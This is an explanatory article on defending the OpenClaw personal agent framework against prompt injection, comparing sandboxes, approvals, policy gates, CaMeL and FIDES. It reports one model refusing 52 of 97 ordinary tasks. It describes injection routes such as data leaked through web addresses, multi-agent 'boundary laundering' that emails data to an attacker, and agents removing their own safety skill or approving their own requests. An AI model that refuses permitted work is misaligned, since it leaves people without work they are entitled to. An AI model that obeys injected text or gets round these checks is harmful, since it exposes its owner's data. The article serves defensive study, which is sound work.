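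Plugins, which add code to OpenClaw, run inside the gateway's process, so the owner has to trust them as much as the gateway. Microsoft recommends restricting where skills and plugins come from and keeping approved ones at a fixed version. A clean malware scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an analysis in which three scanners checked 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub. Of the skills marked as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 0.69% were flagged by all three.

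OpenClaw offers two kinds of sandbox. The owner can run the whole gateway in a container, which protects the rest of the machine but leaves the agent's credentials and chat connections inside the container. Or the owner can keep the gateway on the host and run only the agent's tools in a container. That keeps the credentials outside the container, but a flaw in the gateway then affects the host directly. Microsoft prefers a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, which follows the first approach with stronger isolation. None of these arrangements limits what the agent does with its accounts, so it can still email the same people from a separate computer.

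Removing most tools doesn't make the remaining ones safe. An agent that can only edit a calendar could still delete every event in it.

### Where it may send

Most agent owners want what Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls confinement, which means allowing a borrowed program to use data while ensuring that it can't release the data. This is probably the hardest of the four limits to achieve, because so many ordinary actions can carry data out.

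Messages are the easiest part to restrict. OpenClaw lets the owner confine the messaging tool to the current service or the current conversation, so a hostile web page could no longer get the agent to message a stranger on another app. The agent's ordinary reply could still leak data through a link preview, so the owner has to turn previews off too.

Network limits depend on which part of the program makes the request. OpenClaw's *Docker backend* gives the tool container no network access by default, so an injected shell command inside it can't contact the attacker's server. But *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* describes an architecture in which the agent's runtime fetches web pages outside the container. The agent could therefore still send data out in a web address even when the sandbox settings show "no network". To block that, the owner would have to remove the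 web-fetching tool or restrict the whole gateway's connections. Other sandboxes have different rules. According to OpenClaw, if the owner runs tools on a remote machine, network control depends on how that machine is set up.

Microsoft recommends restricting outgoing connections to known destinations that the work requires. Docker's proxy can block all other hosts. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's security layer for OpenClaw, also stops requests to hosts that aren't on its list, so that the operator can decide whether to allow them. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), the default list includes GitHub and Telegram. Both accept data from anyone with an account, so an owner who uses neither should remove them. A short list rules out open-ended web research, since nobody knows in advance which sites will be useful.

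### A household agent in three parts

Suppose a parent wants an agent to manage the calendar, answer questions in a family group chat and research things like summer camps on the web. If one agent does all three, a hostile camp website could get it to put the family's travel dates into a web address. The parent can instead split the work among three agents.

| Agent | Channel | Readable data | Permitted actions | Destinations |
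|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Direct chat with the parent | The calendar | Add, move and cancel events, without inviting guests | The calendar service and the parent's chat |
| Family | The family group, approved members only | A read-only file of this week's shared events | Answer questions | The family group |
| Research | A separate chat with the parent | The parent's question and public web pages | Search the web and fetch pages | Any website and the parent's chat |

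The calendar agent has its own account, and the parent shares only the calendar with it. Its calendar tool can't add guests, because an invitation is an email that could carry private details to any address. The agent still reads text from strangers, since other people can send the parent invitations, and a hostile invitation could get the agent to delete events. It therefore has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, and the parent should keep a backup of the calendar.

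A small script copies the week's shared events into the family agent's folder each night. OpenClaw's sample profile for a family agent is close to what this agent needs. It has a sandbox, a read-only workspace and no tools except reading. The agent doesn't need a messaging tool because the gateway delivers its replies. Someone in the group might still trick the agent into revealing everything in the file, so the file should contain only events that the whole group may see.

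The research agent uses a browser that isn't logged in to anything. A hostile page can manipulate the agent, but an attacker can steal little beyond the question and what the agent has already found. The question can be sensitive, for instance if it concerns a child's diagnosis.

Three agents on one gateway are not fully separated by default. If the calendar agent ran without a sandbox, text from the family group could end up in its context. The parent therefore has to limit session visibility and turn off messaging between agents, or run separate gateways.

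The division makes some tasks slower. A single agent could find a swimming class on a free afternoon and add it to the calendar from one request. With separate agents, the parent has to ask the calendar agent which afternoons are free, give those to the research agent, and then ask the calendar agent to add the class. The parent sees everything that passes between the agents, but pasting in the whole research report could carry an injection into the calendar agent, so it's better to type just the class's name and time. A grandparent who wants to add a dinner has to ask the parent, and the family agent can't record that someone has become vegetarian.

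Other tasks become impossible. No agent can watch an airline's website and move the airport pickup when a flight is late, because that needs both the web and the calendar. No agent can email the babysitter either. Unattended jobs like these make a personal agent attractive, so some owners will decide the separation isn't worth it.

OpenClaw suggests having a reader agent with few or no tools summarise untrusted text for the main agent, so that hostile text can't reach the main agent directly. But the reader could copy the injection into its summary, or a hostile page could cause it to write something false, so the main agent should treat the summary as untrusted too. OpenClaw also tells owners to list which agents may message each other, because an empty list permits every pair.

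### Asking a person first

If an agent needs broad access, the owner can require it to ask before certain actions. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended separation of privilege, in which a protected action needs two keys held by different people or programs, so that a single deception is not enough to trigger it. Human approval is meant to work this way, with the owner holding the second key.

According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, approvals for shell commands are off by default, but the owner can require a prompt for every command or only for commands outside an allowlist. If nobody answers the prompt, OpenClaw refuses the command by default. An approval applies to the exact command, working folder and program. If OpenClaw can identify the script that a command runs, it also refuses to continue when the script changes after approval. These are good protections against an agent that gets approval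 for one thing and runs another.

Approvals don't help if the owner approves the wrong thing. The prompt shows a command, which means little to someone who doesn't use a command line. An experienced user can tell what the command does, but perhaps not whether it came from the owner's request or a stranger's email. The display can also hide the important part, as when Cursor's approval window left stolen WhatsApp messages out of view. OpenClaw describes approvals as a way to reduce the risk of accidental execution, and notes that an approved command can change any files its permissions allow.

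Permanent approvals vary in scope. For a shell command, "always allow" covers the same command with the same arguments in the same folder, but for an outside tool used through OpenAI's Codex, it can cover any arguments. If that tool sends email, one click could approve every future message to any recipient.

An agent that can control the screen might also be able to approve its own requests. On a Mac, OpenClaw hides its approval panels from the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's built-in mouse and keyboard control while a request is waiting. These protections don't cover browser automation or other companies' control programs, so OpenClaw advises owners not to combine approvals with unrestricted screen control for a model they don't trust.

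Frequent permission prompts can also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem and reports that users of the coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. It also doesn't show how many hostile requests they would catch.

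A rough calculation shows why attention might fade. An owner who answers 20 prompts a day answers 7,300 a year and, at Anthropic's rate, would refuse about 500. If two of the 7,300 came from injections, the owner would have little practice at recognising one, and catching both would barely change the refusal rate. Approval is likely to work better when prompts are rare and easy to understand, such as before a payment, a large deletion or the first message to a new recipient. To address the problem, Anthropic has another model make most of these decisions, which is one of the automatic checks covered in the next section.

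### When the controls fail

Access controls can have faults of their own, and researchers have found many in OpenClaw's. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* classifies 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The gateway's connection layer had the most, with 121, including seven critical ones. Incoming channels had 119, up from 35 in a February snapshot. The rules on which commands may run had 77, and the container boundary had 39. Channels, command rules and containers enforce much of what this section recommends, and together they account for half of the advisories.

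Only 11 advisories concern text entering the model's context. The project generally doesn't count an injection as a vulnerability unless it gets past some other control, so the small count doesn't show that prompt injection is rare. The totals also depend on how hard people looked. A coordinated audit produced the first 73, and a less popular program might have just as many undiscovered faults.

The analysis attributes many of the faults to checks being scattered across the program, so that a fix in one place leaves the others open. The command allowlist was meant to identify a command from its text, but a shell accepts many ways of writing the same command, and researchers kept finding ones that the check missed. Each chat adapter had its own code for checking identity, so the same mistake appeared on one service after another. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that normal use doesn't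 reveal unwanted access paths, and recommended keeping protection mechanisms small and simple enough to inspect line by line.

Two flaws show how an owner could check the settings, find them correct and still be exposed. GitLab lists one in which approving someone for direct messages on iMessage also let them pass the check for restricted groups. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) describes another in which a client with limited rights could permanently change the channel allowlists, which only administrators should be able to do. Version 2026.3.24 fixed this second flaw, which had a severity of 7.1 out of 10.

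Sandboxes have failed as well. On 15 May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed four flaws that an attacker could combine to steal data, gain greater privileges and keep control of the host. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) rates the worst at 9.6 out of 10. The attacker first had to run code inside the sandbox, which SecurityWeek reports could be done through a prompt injection or malicious plugin. One flaw then let the attacker read files outside the permitted folder, and another let them run commands the owner hadn't approved.

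The flaws affected both OpenShell, one of several sandboxes that work with OpenClaw, and a component that connects outside tools. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* reports that version 2026.4.22 fixed all four about three weeks before the disclosure. Cyera also cites two internet scans that found roughly 65,000 and 180,000 public OpenClaw servers. Neither figure measures how many were vulnerable, since many owners use a different sandbox or none.

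The flaws are a poor reason to go without a sandbox. On OpenClaw's default settings, an injected command runs directly on the host, so an attacker would have no sandbox to escape. But an owner who gives an agent riskier work because it has a sandbox is relying on the sandbox software to be correct and up to date.

### What the evidence leaves out

Some benefits of least privilege are clear without an experiment. An agent that can't access the tax folder can't leak it, provided the control works. It's much less clear how much a full set of restrictions reduces harm to owners. Microsoft describes a plausible attack and sensible precautions, but gives no measurements from before and after anyone adopted them. Docker and NVIDIA are describing their own products, so their accounts aren't independent evidence.

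Zheng and colleagues cite one relevant test, by Shan and colleagues (2026), in which OpenClaw's default defences stopped an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios. That supports the case against relying on the defaults, but it doesn't show how well the recommended settings would have worked or which of them would have helped most. A useful trial would give the same tasks and attacks to a default agent and a restricted one, and record how much ordinary work each completed. It would also have to let attackers switch routes, since closing one output may only send them to another.

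A test on a correctly configured machine also doesn't show what happens in people's homes. Zheng and colleagues write that owners without technical training may not understand the risk, may not know which setting addresses it, and may not be able to change it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability holds that people will apply protections correctly only if the controls make sense to them. The household example needs at least four settings to keep three agents apart, and a mistake in any of them might go unnoticed because the agents would still work.

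Zheng and colleagues offer a skill called Aegis4All that checks an owner's settings, guides the owner through repairs and applies rules to the agent's behaviour. It could make the right settings easier to find. But a skill works partly through instructions to the model, and hostile text can influence the same model, so an owner would still need limits that apply even when the model fails to follow its instructions.

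## Can software outside the model stop an injected instruction?

Software outside the model can stop an injected instruction by refusing the tool call it leads to. The model only outputs a request for an action, and the runtime carries it out, so a program between the two can check each request first. Developers who use this approach assume that hostile text will sometimes mislead the model, and they aim to limit the damage.

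OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker and some of the lies will work, so the employer's software limits how much any customer can get. OpenAI doubts that filters on incoming text can replace such limits. It argues that filters usually miss well-developed attacks because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to check it. An attack email about a company restructuring, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing.

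A limit on refunds is easy to write because every refund has an amount, but rules for an agent are harder to write because the owner and a stranger might ask it to send the same email.

### Rules for each tool call

Zhao and colleagues, who built the LivePI benchmark, also tested a defence that runs as an OpenClaw plugin. Before the model reads the prompt, a filter uses fixed text patterns to search it for six kinds of suspicious content, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions or commands hidden in a page's markup. A later check on tool calls uses the filter's findings.

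That later check, the policy gate, runs whenever the model proposes a tool call. It checks the tool, its arguments, the filter's findings and what has already happened in the session. It then allows the call, holds it for a person to approve, or blocks it. If several rules apply, the gate applies the strictest result.

The rules depend on what a call accesses and what happened earlier in the session, as well as on the tool's name. Opening a login key counts as access to a secret, even when the agent uses an ordinary file tool. Once a session has accessed something sensitive, any later call that could send data out, such as a web request, needs approval. After too many blocked calls, the gate blocks all further calls in that session.

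The researchers added seven rules for their own test machine, covering areas such as wallet files, firewall settings, email and sharing data with outsiders. The defence reduced the number of successful LivePI attacks against GPT-5.3-Codex from 46 of 169 (27.2%) to zero. It even stopped the group chat attacks, which no choice of model had helped against. To measure how much the defence interfered with normal use, the researchers ran 123 ordinary OpenClaw tasks from the PinchBench benchmark. Out of 899 tool calls, the gate held eight for approval and blocked one.

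This is a good result for such simple rules, but it is close to a best case, because the researchers wrote the extra rules with LivePI's five attack goals in mind. They say the result doesn't show general protection. Nobody revised the attacks after seeing the rules, and the researchers tested the defence with only one model. They also counted a call held for approval as a stopped attack, so the 0% depends on the owner refusing those calls.

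The 1% interruption rate could also be much higher for some owners. Many of the tools used in PinchBench fell outside the seven extra rules. One of those rules requires approval when the agent reads, searches or sends email, so an agent that mainly handles email could trigger it constantly. Even in the test, the nine interruptions could have affected up to nine of the 123 tasks, or 7%.

One clear advantage of the gate over a text filter is that the wording of the injection matters much less, because a polite request for a wallet file and a crude one lead to the same tool call. To get past the gate, the attacker would have to find a harmful action that the rules don't cover, or a way to disguise one that they do.

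### Two other OpenClaw add-ons

*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes an add-on that inspects text and actions at ten points in OpenClaw's work, from receiving a message to sending a reply. Suspicious text raises a risk score, which fades over time. As the score rises, PRISM first adds a warning to the prompt, then blocks risky tools, and finally stops the agent from starting other agents. The score is meant to catch attacks that build up over several messages, none of which looks alarming alone.

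In a preliminary test with 80 handwritten cases, PRISM blocked 95.5% of 44 attacks and wrongly flagged 13.9% of 36 harmless cases. Without its separate rules for tool calls, it blocked only 54.5% of the attacks. Those rules made the difference by stopping all 18 attacks that involved forbidden tools, unauthorised callers or dangerous commands. They also let through all 15 harmless tool requests. The five false alarms came from the rest of the system, which relies heavily on scanning text.

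This suggests that reliable rules are easier to write for actions than for text, although the test cases came from the developer of the rules. Scanning was also slow. PRISM sends some suspicious text to a small language model on the owner's machine, and one case in 20 took almost 16 seconds or longer.

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines three kinds of protection: safety instructions in a skill, fixed rules in a plugin, and a "Watcher". The Watcher is a second OpenClaw agent that receives a live record of the first agent's work and can make the first agent pause and ask the owner. The researchers tested ClawKeeper with GLM-5 on 140 attacks in seven categories. It stopped 85–90% of the attacks in each category, including 18 of 20 prompt injections, compared with 13 for the best existing tool they tried. All 140 cases were attacks, so the test doesn't measure how often ClawKeeper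 would interrupt ordinary work.

Liu and colleagues added the Watcher because an attacker could inject an instruction telling an agent to remove its own safety skill, and because fixed rules miss new kinds of attack. The Watcher runs separately, so the first agent can't uninstall it. But the Watcher also relies on a language model's judgment rather than a fixed limit, and it reads a record that includes the hostile text, so an attacker might be able to mislead both agents.

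### Separating the plan from the data

Software can distinguish the owner's email from the stranger's only if it tracks where the request, and each part of it, came from. In 2023, Willison proposed a way to do this, called the dual LLM or two-model pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model reads only trusted instructions and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads the emails and web pages but has no access to those tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output in named variables, so the privileged model can have a summary sent to a colleague without reading it.

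Injected text can no longer reach the model that chooses the actions, but it can still change a variable's value. If the variable holds an email address, the attacker can redirect the message. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this in 2025 with CaMeL, which attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes two kinds of tag, one for the value's sources and one for who may read it.

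Suppose the owner asks the agent to send some building plans to an architect, whose address is in the notes from Tuesday's meeting. The notes are in a shared folder, and an attacker has added an injection to them. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools. Without seeing the notes, it writes a short Python program that opens them, extracts the architect's address, opens the plans and emails them to that address.
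2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs this program, opens the notes and tags the text with its source and permitted readers.
3. The interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model and asks for the architect's address. The injection might tell the model to forward the whole inbox, but the model can only return an answer. It could, however, return the attacker's address.
4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable and tags it as coming from the notes.
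5. The interpreter opens the plans, which have their own list of permitted readers.
6. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that examines the proposed call and the tags on its arguments. If the policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the plans, it refuses the attacker's address.

The last step works only if the list of readers is right. If the owner has never shared the plans with the architect, the policy also blocks the correct address. The tags can't distinguish the two addresses because both came from the same notes. Somebody has to confirm the address, but this is a short question that most owners could answer.

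Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls that its program allows, and the privileged model writes that program from trusted information alone. In the example, no text in the notes can add a step that forwards the inbox, whatever the wording and however often the attacker tries. Training a model to resist injections can't provide that guarantee.

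Untrusted data can still influence which part of the program runs. For example, a program might send the plans if the notes call them final and ask for a revision if they don't. An attacker who controls the notes can then choose between those two actions. The existing interpreter also has a known flaw that can leave a variable marked as trusted when an untrusted condition determines whether that variable changes. Software that misses such dependencies may fail to enforce the guarantee.

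### Taint tracking in FIDES

CaMeL's tags are a form of taint tracking, in which software marks data by its origin and copies the mark to anything derived from it. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses the same idea with a more flexible planner. It gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it.

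When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES can then enforce two rules. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the call. It allows data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second rule doesn't stop a stranger from getting the agent to send an email, but it limits what the email can reveal and to whom.

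These rules are very restrictive for an ordinary agent. The model's output inherits the labels of everything in its context, so the agent can't take any consequential action after reading one stranger's email. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted data in variables and showing the planning model only their names. Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, the planning model can choose its next step after each result.

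Some tasks require the planner to know something about the hidden data. Suppose the owner asks the agent to look through three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. A quarantined model reads the emails and answers only yes or no. That single bit is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy can reasonably let the planner see it. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker could still get a false meeting into the calendar, but couldn't make the agent send an email instead.

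Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and about 35 attacker goals, which researchers place in the data the agent reads. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With the rules on, none did, whether or not the agent used FIDES's variables. The variables let the agent get more work done under the rules. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

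| Setting | No defence | Rules only | FIDES with rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than the agent with rules alone, but far fewer than the undefended agent. It did poorly in travel partly because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the share of travel tasks completed rose from 41% to 68%. A better model doesn't help with the many banking tasks that require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, because the rules forbid that.

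Hiding data can also lead to worse decisions. In one task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction's description was hidden in a variable, so the agent judged the transaction by its amount alone and changed the password. The change broke no rule and counted as a success.

The zero also depends on good labels. The researchers marked every data field used by any of AgentDojo's attacks as untrusted, but a real owner wouldn't know which fields those were. They also left out some attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, such as those that changed the agent's text but not its actions.

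### Tests on newer models

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was much more secure in its original AgentDojo tests than spotlighting or removing unneeded tools, with a fairly small drop in completed tasks. Their own tests, published in October 2026, included newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of specialised agents, each group under a coordinating agent, and ran 949 attack cases per model. The table compares these groups with and without CaMeL on every agent.

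| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

CaMeL prevented nearly all successful attacks on GPT-4.1 but halved the number of tasks the model completed. It lowered GPT-5.5's task completion rate by 13 percentage points with no measurable security benefit, because no attack had succeeded against that model without CaMeL. CaMeL could still help protect newer models, since the attacks in this benchmark were not adaptive, and the researchers cite a large public competition in which people found working attacks against every leading model they tried.

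The drop in task completion seems to be smaller for stronger models. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test, and this makes its figures look worse than they should. On the remaining 45, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

These tests also left out policies on data, so they measured only whether an attacker could change the agent's plan. In the architect example, this version of CaMeL would have sent the plans to the attacker's address. Policies would prevent this but could also block more ordinary tasks.

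Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model had to write the whole program before seeing any results. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected. In a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, some agents couldn't get the exact readings they needed and returned readings for a different machine or period, but the coordinating agent's program continued unchanged.

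The trade-off looks worse in *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026). In its test on newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of tasks. Another defence in the same test allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. Many owners would prefer that balance, though that defence lacks CaMeL's guarantee. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which would fit a set of 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may be a single successful attack.

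### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks that still worked in the October tests exploited how agents passed messages to each other. In a separate demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A second agent read the applicant database, which contained an injection, and a third had tools for sending messages. All three used CaMeL. The coordinating agent put the database text into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as a trusted request from its user. The messaging agent sent the summary to the colleague, then emailed it to the attacker.

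Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and keeps text from tools out of the instruction channel. No attack succeeded against it in their tests. With the strongest models, it reduced task completion only slightly further in the maintenance tasks, but on the AgentDojo version it lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate by a further seven percentage points.

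The reader agent that OpenClaw suggests has the same weakness if its summary reaches the main agent as an ordinary message. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each takes instructions from one other agent. It does not yet extend to agents that message each other freely or share files.

### Checking the outgoing address

OpenAI's check on outgoing web addresses is much narrower and interferes less with the agent's work. It lets an agent load an address automatically only if that exact address is already in a public index. It works without recognising an injection, labelling the data or fixing a plan in advance.

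OpenAI chose this over a list of trusted sites partly because strict lists produce frequent false alarms, which get people used to clicking through warnings. Requiring an exact match still blocks some harmless requests. For example, a private link to the user's own shared document is unlikely to be in a public index.

The check now covers several of OpenAI's products, including page visits in its Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research. Rehberger, writing on Embrace The Red, calls it a significant improvement but warns that some of OpenAI's own developers might not know to use it. An earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps. An attacker can still leak small amounts of data through the choice of known addresses, as described earlier.

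OpenAI promises only that its check prevents quiet leaks through the web address itself. An agent can still load an approved page, follow an injection on it, and delete a file or send an email. The check would suit a self-hosted research agent well, but the owner would need access to a similar index of public addresses.

### What these designs leave open

CaMeL and FIDES protect the plan from text that the agent reads while working, but they trust the user's request and the tool descriptions. In LivePI's setup, OpenClaw passed group members' messages to the model as user requests, so under either design a stranger's message could have become the plan. LivePI's gate stopped those attacks because it checks the action regardless of who requested it. CaMeL and FIDES would also trust a malicious tool description, like the one in the WhatsApp experiment, or a false memory that had lost its untrusted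 label.

An injection can also do harm without causing a forbidden action. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that causes the quarantined model to write an empty summary, which the agent then sends as planned. Similarly, a false product review could change the agent's recommendation. A stricter policy could also require the content of every message to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't pass on a summary of a stranger's email.

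The policies can be wrong. CaMeL's are Python functions, which most owners can't write or check, and they depend on a record of who may read each file. A company's document system may already have that record. On a home computer, most files belong to the machine's owner, so someone would have to decide which relatives, friends and tradespeople may see each one.

Even a correct policy can fail if an attacker controls an account or service that it permits. If an attacker has taken over the architect's email account, CaMeL can deliver the plans to the attacker without breaking a rule. FIDES doesn't prevent leaks through the agent's choice of actions. Someone who can see which tools the agent uses may learn a little about the private data that influenced the choice. According to Costa and colleagues, preventing this completely would essentially require barring the agent from any publicly visible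 action once it has read anything private.

Open-ended requests are the hardest to protect. If the owner asks the agent to deal with the inbox, the right steps depend on the emails' contents, so the privileged model can't plan them all in advance. The owner could have the quarantined model choose from a fixed menu of actions, such as filing an email, drafting a reply or adding an event. An attacker could then cause only the actions on the menu, but an email that needed anything else would have to wait for the owner.

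In AgentDojo, the right sequence of actions depended on what the agent read in 5% of the workspace tasks but more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. A fixed plan therefore suits many routine office jobs, but paying a bill according to its printed instructions still requires either trusting the bill or having a person check it.
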